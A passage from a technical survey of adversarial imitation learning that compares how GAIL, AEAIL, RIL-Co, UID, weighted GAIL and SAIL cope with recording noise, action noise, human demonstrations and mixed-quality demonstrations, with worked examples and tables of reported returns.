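| DIFO | The same, for state transitions | Yes | Near zero |
| RED | Predictor of a random network's outputs | No | Usually near zero, but can be high by accident |
| EBIL | Energy at one noise level | No | Unreliable beyond the reach of the noise |
| NEAR | Energies at several noise levels | Only when the noise level switches | Falls with distance, within reach of the widest noise |
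| SMILING | Separate diffusion models of expert and learner | Only the learner's model | Strongly negative |
| PWIL | Nothing; the designer chooses a distance | No | Falls as the chosen distance grows |
| EnergyFlow | Energy of the expert's actions in each state | No | Unreliable in unfamiliar states |

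## How far performance falls when demonstrations are noisy

Most of the scores so far come from clean demonstrations by a trained network. Noise can enter a dataset in several ways, and for adversarial imitation it matters whether any policy could have produced the noisy data. The table assumes an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, so it shows only which behavior would best satisfy the matching objective.

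| Fault | What happens | Can a policy match the data exactly? | Return of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording noise | Sensors or software distort the stored states or actions of a good expert | Usually not | – |
| Action noise | The expert really takes some random actions | Yes | The disturbed expert's return |
| Mixed quality | Some pairs or trajectories come from a worse policy | Yes | A weighted average of the policies' returns |
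| Human irregularity | A person pauses, changes speed or varies the approach | Yes, unless the agent has a different time limit or different actions | The person's return |

### Recording noise

Recording noise corrupts the record of the expert's behaviour but not the behaviour itself. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, assume that random noise corrupts each stored state and each stored action with a small probability p. The noise affects states and actions independently, because different sensors usually record them. Typical causes are sensor interference and jitter in a robot's control system.

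In the earlier one-dimensional example, the expert's states are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Recording noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation of the stored states to about 0.32. The states visited by a policy that copies the expert perfectly still have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ideal log density ratio is ℓ = −1.15 + 45x².

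| State x | ℓ | GAIL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 2.90 | 2.95 |

The perfect policy earns the least reward in the middle of the expert's true range of states and more as it moves away from the middle. If the agent can spread its states as widely as the noisy demonstrations, training pushes it to do so, and it ends up imitating the noise. Often it can't, because noise may create states that no policy can produce, such as a robot's foot below the floor.

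The discriminator can then separate the two datasets no matter how well the agent behaves. In the example, an ideal classifier is right 75% of the time. Walker2d's state contains 17 numbers, and if each were like the one in the example, with independent noise, the classifier would be right about 99.9% of the time. The reward saturates even though the policy has nothing left to learn.

The problem arises because only the expert's data are noisy. If the agent's pairs had the same normally distributed noise, the two noisy distributions would be equal only when the original ones were equal, and the expert's policy would again be the best one. A robot that records the demonstrations and its own practice through the same sensors is therefore in a better position than an agent in the usual experiment, where researchers add noise only to the demonstrations.

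Noise affects behavioural cloning differently. With enough data, zero-mean noise in the stored actions averages out when a clone minimises squared error, but noise in the stored states does not. If the expert in the example corrects each deviation with an action proportional to x, a linear clone learns to correct with only a tenth of the expert's strength, because the recorded states have ten times the variance of the true ones.

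Gaps in the recording do less harm to a discriminator. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) simulates incomplete data by randomly removing 20% of the observations from each trajectory. A discriminator that classifies single state-action pairs would have fewer examples, but one that classifies transitions would be trained on some jumps of two or more steps recorded as a single step, which no agent could reproduce.

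In experiments reported in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, Shrestha (2025) found that recording noise lowers AIRL's performance. Shrestha also tested two remedies that infer hidden information from the noisy sequences. On four simulated tasks, these remedies helped AIRL learn the reward but were less effective at helping it reproduce the expert's behaviour.

### AEAIL's test with noisy recordings

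*Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* compares a classifier with an auto-encoder on the same noisy recordings. Zhang and colleagues added normally distributed noise, written as (0, 0.3), to the expert data for four MuJoCo tasks. They used (0, 0.03) for Ant and Humanoid, which are much more sensitive to noise. The notation does not show whether the second number is the standard deviation or the variance.

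The table gives average returns over five training runs. The classifier uses GAIL's objective, and the fixed distance is PWIL's reward. Both methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Expert | Classifier, clean | Classifier, noisy | Fixed distance, clean | Fixed distance, noisy | AEAIL, clean | AEAIL, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,865 | 4,259 | 3,358 | 4,226 | 4,043 | 4,810 | 4,149 |
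| Hopper | 3,195 | 3,152 | 1,361 | 3,051 | 2,854 | 3,125 | 2,935 |
| Swimmer | 142 | 106 | 93 | 32 | 33 | 111 | 85 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,194 | 6,964 | 3,148 | 6,376 | 4,933 | 7,458 | 7,017 |
| Ant | 5,731 | 4,998 | 3,353 | 4,808 | 729 | 5,394 | 5,204 |
| Humanoid | 5,188 | 3,257 | 1,110 | 3,466 | 2,321 | 4,717 | 3,721 |

With noisy demonstrations, the classifier's return fell by more than half on Hopper and HalfCheetah, while AEAIL's fell by about 6%. AEAIL's overall scaled return fell from 0.921 to 0.813, and the best alternative on noisy data, the fixed distance, scored 0.539. Dividing each of the classifier's returns by the expert's and averaging gives about 0.49 on noisy data, compared with 0.83 on clean data.

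AEAIL did not have the top score on Swimmer, where FAIRL scored 97 and the classifier 93. AEAIL also lost a larger share of its clean score than the classifier did. On Humanoid, the standard deviation of AEAIL's returns rose from 346 with clean data to 1,831 with noisy data. The expert's return is less than one standard deviation above AEAIL's average, so some runs probably ended far below that average.

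The fixed distance is a useful comparison because it has no trained discriminator. On Walker2d and Hopper it lost only 4% and 6% of its return, and AEAIL's lead over it was smaller than the variation between runs. This suggests that AEAIL's advantage on these two tasks comes mostly from avoiding the classifier's weakness, which other rewards can also avoid. On Ant, the fixed distance's return collapsed with a tenth as much noise, while AEAIL's hardly changed. The test does not include VAIL or a classifier with spectral normalisation, either of which might have held up better than the plain classifier.

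Testing one noise level per task also can't show how performance falls as noise increases. *RILe* (2024) added normally distributed noise of several strengths to the states or actions of Humanoid demonstrations, and its own method beat GAIL and AIRL at every level. Without noise, GAIL scored 5,709 and AIRL 5,623, while RIL-Co and IC-GAIL, two methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, scored 576 and 610. A method's score without noise matters as much as its decline, because a method that starts at 600 could lose nothing to noise and still be useless.

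### Why reconstruction may ignore independent noise

Zhang and colleagues argue that an auto-encoder does not easily overfit to noise. The usual explanation is that its bottleneck forces it to compress the input into a short code. Such a code can describe how a walking robot's joints move together, but independent noise has no such pattern. If a linear auto-encoder compresses Humanoid's 393 inputs to 100 numbers, its reconstruction can keep only about a quarter of the noise.

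In an ideal case on HalfCheetah, the auto-encoder always outputs the clean version of its input. If each of the 23 inputs has noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total squared error for a noisy expert state-action pair averages 2.07, which corresponds to an AEAIL reward of 0.33. A clean pair from the agent has no error and gets a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to imitate the noise.

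Part of this argument holds exactly for any linear auto-encoder. Independent zero-mean noise adds its own squared term to the average squared error, so the auto-encoder can't rebuild the noisy recordings better on average than it rebuilds a perfect copy of the expert's behaviour. AEAIL's networks are non-linear, however, and its adversarial loss favours any auto-encoder that does rebuild the noisy recordings better.

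A linear classifier also cannot detect zero-mean noise, because such noise leaves the average of every input unchanged. In theory, then, the protection comes from limiting what the network can represent, and a small enough classifier provides the same protection.

The bottleneck explanation fits AEAIL's networks poorly. Their hidden layers have 100 units, while Swimmer has 10 inputs, Hopper 14, and Walker2d and HalfCheetah 23. Only Ant, with 119 inputs, and Humanoid have more inputs than the layers have units. An auto-encoder wide enough to copy its whole input could explain the result on Swimmer, but AEAIL resisted noise well on Hopper, which has nearly as few inputs. Limited training and a smooth learned function more likely explain the noise resistance on the smaller tasks.

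AEAIL's reward formula can explain only a small part of its gain on noisy demonstrations. The formula gives badly distorted pairs little influence on training. The Jensen-Shannon variant, which sets D = e^(−E), doesn't limit their influence, because its loss on expert pairs is the reconstruction error E itself. It still beat the best alternative by 44.9%, compared with 50.7% for the original.

None of these explanations applies to consistent mistakes. If a badly calibrated sensor records one joint angle 0.3 too high in every pair, the auto-encoder reconstructs the offset as easily as the true angle. It also reconstructs a detour that the demonstrator always takes. AEAIL's experiments test only independent noise, which is the easiest kind to filter out.

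### Action noise

When an expert actually takes random actions, the demonstrations are consistent, because the recorded states are the ones those actions led to. The data describe a worse policy, but one that can be carried out in the environment, so the agent can match it. Suppose the driver on the path means to go straight, but the wheel slips and the vehicle swerves at one step in ten. The driver's return falls from 10 to 5.26, and a perfect imitator gets the same return. Time in the ditch makes up 47% of the discounted data, and GAIL treats being there as expert behaviour.

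Running the trained policy without its randomness can recover much of the lost performance. Driving straight is still the most likely action, so a vehicle that always takes the most likely action stays on the path and earns 10. This works only if random mistakes are rarer than the right action in each state. With continuous actions and zero-mean noise, taking the policy's average action has the same effect.

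In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested their method, ILDE, on action noise in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Each action in the demonstration had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. ILDE adds two rewards to VAIL's classifier reward: a curiosity reward for transitions that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly, and an exploration bonus for rarely visited states.

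| Share of random actions | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDE's average score | 11,453 | 12,353 | 8,893 | 9,935 | 9,728 | 10,735 |

ILDE scored more than four times the original expert's average of 1,918 at every noise level. Its scores did not decline steadily as noise increased, and it scored higher with half the actions random than with 5% random. Zhao and colleagues did not tune any settings for this test and ran it on only one game.

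The result is weak evidence about whether a classifier withstands action noise, because the classifier did not visibly improve ILDE's score on this game. ILDE also averaged 11,453 with clean demonstrations and no classifier reward. VAIL's reward alone scored 91. Much of ILDE's score seems to come from the curiosity reward, since removing it reduced the score to 3,233. Random actions may not harm that reward much, because the game still responds to them by its normal rules, so the transitions remain correct examples of how the game works.

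Random actions can even help a method that doesn't copy them. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* proposes Cago, which uses the states in a demonstration as practice goals of increasing difficulty and ignores how the expert moved between them. On Disassemble, where a robot arm must take a nut off a peg, Cago's success rate rose from 80% to 96% when the researchers replaced 20% of the expert's actions with random ones. They attribute the gain to pauses and detours in the noisy demonstrations, which covered more of the task's states. An agent that matches occupancy measures would reproduce those pauses and detours.

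Studies of cloning methods show more fully how performance changes with the noise level. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) trained its method and the baselines on a simulated teacher whose actions were made steadily noisier. They performed about equally without noise, and the new method's lead grew as the noise increased. At the highest noise levels in a car-racing task, every method performed close to chance. A comparison at a single noise level can therefore show a large advantage or none.

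### Mixed-quality demonstrations

Suppose a share α of the state-action pairs comes from a good policy with return J_good, and the rest from a bad policy with return J_bad. The dataset's occupancy measure is α·ρ_good + (1 − α)·ρ_bad. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so a policy that matches the dataset exactly earns

α·J_good + (1 − α)·J_bad

For example, suppose one driver always goes straight and earns 10, while another swerves at the first step and earns 1. If each supplies half the data, a policy that matches the combined data perfectly earns 5.5. The combined occupancy is 5 for (path, straight), 0.5 for (path, swerve) and 4.5 for the ditch, so the matching policy drives straight with probability 5/5.5, or about 0.91, when it is on the path. It usually stays on the path for a while and then swerves, which neither driver does.

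This differs from tossing a coin at every step to decide which driver to copy, which would earn only 1.82. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, since its datasets combine pairs that two policies visited separately instead of recording one demonstrator who switches between them.

Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward and used its final version as the good policy and an early version as the bad one. Each dataset contained 30,000 pairs. They ran GAIL on all the data and on the good pairs alone. The tables give average returns over five training runs, and the dataset's average follows the formula above.

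With half the pairs from the bad policy:

| Task | Good policy | Bad policy | Dataset average | GAIL, good pairs only | GAIL, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,766 | 1,266 | 4,016 | 5,660 | 1,387 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,948 | 4,030 | 9,989 | 9,278 | 3,036 |
| Swimmer | 340 | 42 | 191 | 294 | 77 |
| Walker2d | 5,639 | 554 | 3,097 | 3,703 | 949 |

With 90% from the bad policy:

| Task | Dataset average | GAIL, good pairs only | GAIL, all pairs |
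|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,816 | 5,542 | 1,440 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 9,194 | 3,163 |
| Swimmer | 71 | 244 | 37 |
| Walker2d | 1,063 | 3,533 | 738 |

GAIL did far worse than the formula predicts. On Ant, when half the demonstrations were bad, a policy that matched the data exactly would earn 4,016, but GAIL earned 1,387, barely more than the bad policy. On HalfCheetah it did worse than the bad policy. Pan and colleagues attribute GAIL's low scores to its treating every demonstration as optimal. That explains why its return was below the good policy's, but not why it was below the dataset's average.

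GAIL reached 5,542 on Ant from just the 3,000 good pairs in the second dataset, almost as much as from 15,000, so a shortage of good data does not explain the gap. GAIL's ordinary imitation error explains some of the gap, particularly on HalfCheetah, where GAIL earned only 58% of the good policy's return even from good data. On Ant it earned 84%, and 84% of the dataset's average would be about 3,360.

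Episode length may also matter on some tasks. The formula weights the two policies by their share of pairs, and short episodes contain few pairs. Suppose Walker2d's good episodes last 1,000 steps and its bad ones 250. Equal shares of pairs then mean four bad episodes for every good one, and a policy that matches the demonstrations exactly averages 1,571 per episode instead of 3,097. Episode length can't explain the result on HalfCheetah, where all episodes run to the time limit.

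The most likely remaining cause is that GAIL's training gets stuck on the bad behaviour. The bad policy is an early stage of the good one's training, so a learner probably finds it first. If half the data is bad and the two policies visit different states, an ideal discriminator gives an agent that copies the bad policy exactly a reward of log 1.5, or 0.41, at every step. The good policy's states would give a much higher reward, but the agent never reaches them. The states in between appear in neither policy's data and give no reward, so small changes to the agent's policy lower its reward.

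In theory, an agent that copies only the bad policy still has much to gain by matching the good data too. On Ho and Ermon's scale, which has a maximum of 1.39, its divergence from the demonstrations is 0.43 when half the data is bad and 0.07 when 90% is. Minimising the divergence should therefore produce very different policies from the two datasets. GAIL's returns on Ant and HalfCheetah were nearly the same for both, as one would expect if the agent had learned the bad behaviour each time. On Swimmer and Walker2d, the larger share of good data raised the returns.

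The policy network is another obstacle. Pan and colleagues trained their agents with SAC, whose standard policy gives a single-peaked distribution over actions. If the good policy pushes a leg forward from some posture and the bad one pushes it back, the peak must lie near one of these movements or somewhere between them. A policy that matches the demonstrations exactly exists in principle, but this network may be unable to represent it. The published scores don't show how much each obstacle contributes to the fall in performance.

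*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* disturbed the expert's actions until 30% or 50% of the demonstrations failed. GAIL and PWIL did significantly worse on robot manipulation tasks with these data. GAIL was already unstable and mostly failed on the study's tasks with clean demonstrations, so its decline is weaker evidence about the effect of noise than Pan and colleagues' comparison.

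### Demonstrations by people

Artificial noise allows controlled experiments, but it differs from the mistakes people make. *AWLS* (2026) creates low-quality robot demonstrations by adding noise to a trained agent's actions, where each disturbance depends partly on the previous one. The paper acknowledges that this noise averages out around the agent's original action, whereas people hesitate, re-grasp objects, take indirect routes and pause.

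Orsini and colleagues give the example of a person who stops to think before acting. Suppose their hand waits above an object for 19 steps and grasps it on the 20th, so 95% of the actions recorded in that state are to do nothing. A policy without memory can match this by grasping with probability 0.05 at each step. Its average wait is the same, but its waits vary widely, and about one in 20 lasts 60 steps or more. Always choosing the most likely action removed the driver's random mistakes, but here the policy would never grasp the object.

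The human demonstrations in Orsini and colleagues' study came from two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The demonstrators decided when to stop, while every agent episode lasted 200 steps. Some demonstrations were longer than that, so an agent had to make similar movements at a different speed. The true reward is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped just before that point. Some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed.

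An exact match may therefore be impossible even though the recordings are accurate. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is why GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), worked best with human data, while AIRL's worked best with data from trained agents. Unlike AIRL's divergence, GAIL's has an upper limit. If the agent can't avoid a movement that appears in no demonstration, and ℓ is −5 there, GAIL's reward is about 0.007 but AIRL's is −5, which may discourage the agent from doing that part of the task at all. GAIL's usual advantage from encouraging long episodes can't explain the result, because all the agents' episodes had the same length.

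With human demonstrations, the discriminator worked better when it was smaller and more strongly regularised, and sometimes when it was given different inputs. With demonstrations from trained agents, giving the discriminator actions as well as states improved most results. On the door task with human demonstrations, leaving the actions out worked better. An agent that moves at a different speed from the demonstrator needs different actions even when it passes through similar states, so the recorded actions may be more misleading than helpful.

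These findings come from two tasks, and the hypotheses about speed and divergence were not tested separately. They still give reason to doubt rankings based only on demonstrations from trained agents, since the best reward formula and the best discriminator inputs both changed with the source of the data. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) reported a more severe failure. Its imitation baselines appeared unable to learn at all from human demonstrations of landing a simulated spacecraft, a task usually considered simple.

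## Resisting bad demonstrations without labels

A policy that exactly matches a mixed dataset earns only the average return of the demonstrators, weighted by how much data each supplied. To do better, the learner has to give good data more influence than bad data. In the hardest version of the problem, the demonstrations come with no scores or rankings, so the learner has to identify the good data itself.

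### What one mixture leaves open

As in the previous section, let α be the share of good data:

ρ_demo = α·ρ_good + (1 − α)·ρ_bad

With unlimited data the learner knows ρ_demo exactly, but many combinations of α, ρ_good and ρ_bad give the same ρ_demo. In the earlier example, one driver always goes straight, another swerves into the ditch at the first step, and each supplies half the data. The same data would result if the swerving driver supplied only 30% and the other 70% came from someone who swerves at about one step in 26. Even a learner that knew exactly how the first-step swerver behaves could not rule this out. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) describes the ambiguity in general terms, with part of the known component moving into the unknown one and the shares changing to compensate. The answer is unique if the unknown component contains none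 of the known one, a condition called irreducibility. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) points out that even then, estimates of the share can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case.

The dataset also doesn't show which component is the good one. A film crew that wanted the car in the ditch could record exactly the same dataset and count the bad drivers as the good ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the case where half the data are real (α = ½) and the fake half may differ only by a large shift. Nothing in such a dataset shows which half is real.

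*On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved that two unlabelled datasets are enough to estimate a classifier's error without bias, if they contain different, known shares of the two classes. With only one unlabelled dataset, no reweighting of the loss gives an unbiased estimate when the classes are separable. An agent that practises in the environment has a second dataset, its own behaviour, but nobody knows what share of it is good.

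### RIL-Co and symmetric losses

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use the agent's data in this way. Their method, RIL-Co, assumes that α is more than one half but otherwise unknown. It also assumes that the agent's behaviour is always a mixture of the same two components:

ρ_π = κ·ρ_good + (1 − κ)·ρ_bad

κ is near 0 at the start, because an untrained agent behaves much like the bad demonstrators, and it is 1 when the agent has learned the expert's policy. In this model, the demonstrations and the agent's data differ only in their shares of good behaviour, so a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can learn to tell good behaviour from bad.

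How well it learns this depends on the loss. Let g be the classifier's score for a state-action pair, which is positive if the pair looks like a demonstration. The cost is ℓ(g) if the pair's label is "demonstration" and ℓ(−g) if it is "agent". A loss is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = c

for every z, where c is a constant. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z) is symmetric, with c = 1. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), which GAIL uses, is not, because the sum is 1.39 at z = 0, 1.63 at z = 1 and 3.10 at z = 3.

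Consider a bad pair among the demonstrations. Its correct cost would be ℓ(−g), but its label makes the cost ℓ(g), which for a symmetric loss equals c − ℓ(−g). Apart from the constant, the wrong label subtracts exactly what a correct label would have added, so each wrongly labelled bad pair cancels a correctly labelled one. Let R be the average cost of separating good pairs from bad ones with correct labels, with equal weight on both classes. The cost on the mixed data is then

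(α − κ)·R + c·(1 − α + κ)/2

As long as α is greater than κ, the classifier with the lowest R also has the lowest loss on the mixed data. The proof follows *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019), which showed that non-symmetric losses leave an "excessive term". This term contains the average of ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) over the wrongly labelled pairs, and for the logistic loss it grows as the classifier becomes more confident.

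The table compares three classifiers when 60% of the demonstrations and 40% of the agent's data are good.

| Score on good / bad pairs | Logistic loss, correct labels | Logistic loss, mixed data | Sigmoid loss, correct labels | Sigmoid loss, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 / −3 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| +1 / −1 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the logistic loss, the mixed data reverse the ranking of the classifiers, so one that gives every pair the same score has a lower loss than one that confidently separates good pairs from bad. The sigmoid loss keeps the ranking, although the differences in loss shrink to a fifth of their size.

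With unlimited capacity, a model trained with the logistic loss would still give scores of +0.41 and −0.41, which have the right signs but are weak. A symmetric loss has a drawback too, since Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the class probability cannot be recovered from the score that minimizes it. That score shows only whether a pair is more typical of good or bad behaviour, so it does not provide the density ratio that GAIL's discriminator estimates.

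### Keeping the classifier pointed the right way

The factor α − κ shrinks as the agent improves. With α = 0.6, it reaches zero when 60% of the agent's behaviour is good. Beyond that point it is negative, so the best classifier scores bad behaviour higher than good. Changing GAIL's loss to a symmetric one is therefore not enough, because training would settle at κ = α, where the agent reproduces the original mixture of good and bad behaviour.

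RIL-Co remedies this by adding bad pairs to the agent's side of the comparison, so that they make up a share λ of it. The factor becomes α − κ(1 − λ), shown here for α = 0.6.

| Good share of the agent's behaviour, κ | Factor with no added pairs | Factor with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

If λ = 0.5 and α is above one half, the factor stays positive throughout training. Tangkaratt and colleagues prove that the expert's policy then has the highest reward.

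The proof, however, assumes that samples of bad behaviour are available. With such samples, most of the demonstrations wouldn't need to be good, because even at α = 0.2, a λ of 0.9 would keep the factor at 0.1 or more. But they are labelled data, so RIL-Co has to guess them by pseudo-labelling, which treats demonstrations with negative scores as bad. It keeps λ at 0.5, the smallest value that always works under the majority assumption, so that guessed labels don't outweigh the agent's real data.

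A classifier that trains on its own predictions tends to become overconfident. If it gives a good demonstration a negative score, the next update treats that demonstration as bad and lowers its score further. RIL-Co limits this by co-training, which splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains one classifier on each. To find bad pairs for the first classifier, the second scores 640 pairs from its own half and passes on the 128 with the lowest scores. The first does the same for the second. The agent's reward is ℓ(−g), where g is the first classifier's score.

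RIL-Co sets ℓ to the average of the sigmoid loss and a normalised logistic loss. Normalising a loss means dividing its value at z by the sum of its values at z and −z, which makes any loss symmetric. The combined loss lies between 0 and 1, and so does the reward.

### RIL-Co's results by noise rate

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested RIL-Co on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant in PyBullet, another physics simulator. They trained a policy on the true reward and saved six snapshots during training. The best snapshot supplied 10,000 good pairs, and the other five supplied up to 7,500 bad ones. On Ant, the best snapshot had a return of 3,500 and the others had returns from 0 to 1,400. They trained each method for 20 million environment steps, with five runs per setting.

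| Stated noise rate | Actual share of bad pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | GAIL tended to beat RIL-Co |
| 0.1 | 9% | RIL-Co was about level with the best GAIL variants |
| 0.2 | 20% | RIL-Co was best |
| 0.3 | 33% | RIL-Co was best |
| 0.4 | 43% | RIL-Co was best |

GAIL and FAIRL got worse as the noise rate rose, as expected of methods that match the whole dataset. GAIL with RIL-Co's loss but no pseudo-labels was also less robust than the full method, which agrees with the theory. Another variant used the "unhinged" loss 1 − z, which is symmetric but has no lower bound. It did very poorly on Walker2d and Ant even with clean demonstrations, probably because the scores can grow without limit. RIL-Co did worse with the logistic loss, and worse with a single classifier that labelled its own data, so both its usual loss and its use of two classifiers help.

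VILD, a method that models bad demonstrations as good actions plus normally distributed noise, performed badly even at a noise rate of 0.1. On a separate Ant dataset with that kind of noise, VILD did much better, and RIL-Co roughly matched it. RIL-Co therefore doesn't depend on one form of action noise.

The test suits RIL-Co's assumption about the agent, because the bad pairs came from early stages of reinforcement learning, which an agent is likely to pass through on its way to the good policy. An expert who competently performs the wrong task would be a harder case. Robustness also lowers performance on clean data, which Tangkaratt and colleagues attribute to bias from the pseudo-labels. The drop may be very large on harder tasks. In the Humanoid comparison in the previous section, RIL-Co's return with clean demonstrations was about a tenth of GAIL's.

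### UID: subtracting the agent from the demonstrations

RIL-Co requires most of the data to be good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) drops that requirement. Its method, UID, uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from examples of one known class and a set that mixes both classes. UID treats the agent's data as the known class and the demonstrations as the mixture. PUGAIL, the regulariser described earlier, reverses these roles.

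UID assumes that a share η of the demonstrations resembles the agent's current behaviour. (The paper calls this share α.) When UID builds on GAIL, its discriminator maximises

average of log D over demonstrations − η · average of log D over agent data + η · average of log(1 − D) over agent data

The subtraction removes the agent-like part of the demonstrations, so only the rest counts as expert behaviour. If the assumption held exactly, the sum of the first two terms could never exceed zero, and UID enforces that limit. The reward is still −log(1 − D).

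Where the assumption holds, maximising this expression gives D = 1 − η·ρ_π/ρ_demo. (The paper's formula has η and 1 − η swapped.) The reward is then ℓ − log η, where ℓ is the log ratio of the whole dataset's density to the agent's. This is AIRL's reward plus a constant, which is 0.36 at η = 0.7. UID's ideal reward therefore contains no information about which demonstrations are good, and by the paper's theorem, training ends when the agent matches the entire mixture.

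Any benefit has to come earlier in training. A GAIL agent can get stuck copying the bad half of a dataset because it would lose reward by leaving. With η = 0.5, UID's ideal reward in the same position is zero, so the agent loses nothing by leaving. Wang and colleagues describe UID as self-paced because the agent first imitates the good demonstrations, which differ most from its clumsy behaviour, and only later the others. If that is right, training for too long could undo the benefit.

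The experiments tested UID on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. One good policy and three worse ones each supplied a quarter of the demonstrations. The worse policies were either early checkpoints or the good policy with noise added to its actions. UID was built on two adversarial methods, GAIL and a Wasserstein version of it, and improved the return in all 12 comparisons, by 8% to 52%. The improvement over GAIL was statistically significant in four of six comparisons.

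GAIL's discriminator classified most bad demonstrations as expert data, while UID's distinguished them from the good ones much better. UID's accuracy on good demonstrations then declined during training, as the self-paced account predicts. Setting η to 0.7 usually worked best on Ant, whatever the true share of good data.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to fit a nut onto a peg after seeing ten human demonstrations, only three of which counted as optimal. UID did best of the five methods compared. This test is more informative about real mistakes than the locomotion tests, but it covers only one task, with 5,000 recorded pairs.

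### Weights from the discriminator and the policy

Another approach is to give each demonstrated pair its own weight in the discriminator's loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, derive a weight from quantities that GAIL already computes:

w(s,a) = [π(a|s) · D/(1 − D)]^(1/(β + 1))

Here π is the agent's policy and β is a positive constant. A pair gets a high weight if the discriminator scores it as expert-like and the agent is also likely to choose the action in it.

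The derivation starts from the advantage, the extra return an action earns over the demonstrators' average in that state. The best way to improve on the demonstrators without moving too far from them is to weight their data by e^(advantage/β). The advantage is unknown, so the derivation replaces it with log π_demo(a|s), using AIRL's result that the logarithm of an expert's action probability gives the advantage. But that result assumes an expert who is optimal apart from deliberate randomness, while the method is meant for demonstrators who don't meet that assumption.

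After the substitution, the ideal weight is π_demo(a|s)^(1/β), which measures how common an action is. If the demonstrators take the right action 80% of the time and β is 1, weighting raises its share to 94%. If they take it only 20% of the time, weighting lowers its share to 6%. Weighting therefore reduces the share of mistakes that are rarer than the right action and increases the share of mistakes that are more common. Wang and colleagues argue that good demonstrations tend to follow regular patterns while mistakes differ from one another. In that case, the right action could be the most common one even if most actions are wrong.

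Training begins with a warm-up in which every weight is 1, and the weights stop changing before training ends. The table gives the distance travelled when half the data came from the best policy and half from an early checkpoint.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | Weighted GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 178 | 136 | 114 | 182 |
| HalfCheetah | 196 | 118 | 85 | 190 |
| Walker2d | 24.7 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 18.1 |
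| Hopper | 18.6 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 14.5 |

Weighted GAIL clearly beat GAIL on all four tasks, and it still beat GAIL on three of them when the data was worse and included nothing from the best policy. On Ant, three checkpoints of increasing quality supplied equal amounts of data and received average weights of 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587, so the weights reflected quality rather than the amount of data. This is probably because better-trained policies vary their actions less, which raises the probability density of each action. On Atari games the gains were mostly small. Weighted GAIL scored 1,835 on Beam Rider, compared with 1,541 for GAIL, and was slightly behind on Hero.

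Performance depended heavily on the share of good demonstrations. On Ant, weighted GAIL outperformed GAIL when 25% of the demonstrations were good, and by a wider margin at 50%, but both methods failed at 12.5%. In UID's later tests on the same task, weighted GAIL was the best method at 50% but no better than GAIL below 25%, while UID still outperformed GAIL.

### Selecting demonstrations by their learned reward

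*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) uses a simpler rule. Its method, SAIL, builds on Wasserstein GAIL, whose critic learns a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 5. SAIL gives a demonstrated state-action pair a weight of 1 if its reward is at least a threshold K, and 0 otherwise. A soft version uses the weight σ(r − K), so pairs close to the threshold keep some influence.

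SAIL first trains without weights for about 10% of the total interactions. It then sets K to the median reward in a batch of demonstrations, which excludes half of them, and gradually lowers it towards the minimum. For example, if the median is 3, the minimum is 1 and K falls at a steady rate, K ends at 1.2. A pair with a reward of 1.5 is excluded at first and included by the end, and its soft weight rises from 0.18 to 0.57.

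The rule relies on good demonstrations getting high learned rewards. This is plausible while the agent is bad, since the critic then gives low rewards to demonstrations that resemble the agent's behaviour. It becomes less plausible as the agent improves, because once the agent reproduces the good demonstrations, the bad ones are the easiest to distinguish from its behaviour. If the falling threshold readmits them, training tends to raise their scores. Like UID, SAIL may mostly delay the influence of bad data rather than remove it.

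The delay helped considerably in experiments. The table gives average returns over five runs with demonstrations from the four worst of six checkpoints.

| Task | GAIL | Wasserstein GAIL | SAIL, hard weights | SAIL, soft weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36 | 1,210 | 1,655 | 1,729 |
| HalfCheetah | 326 | 462 | 3,924 | 4,035 |
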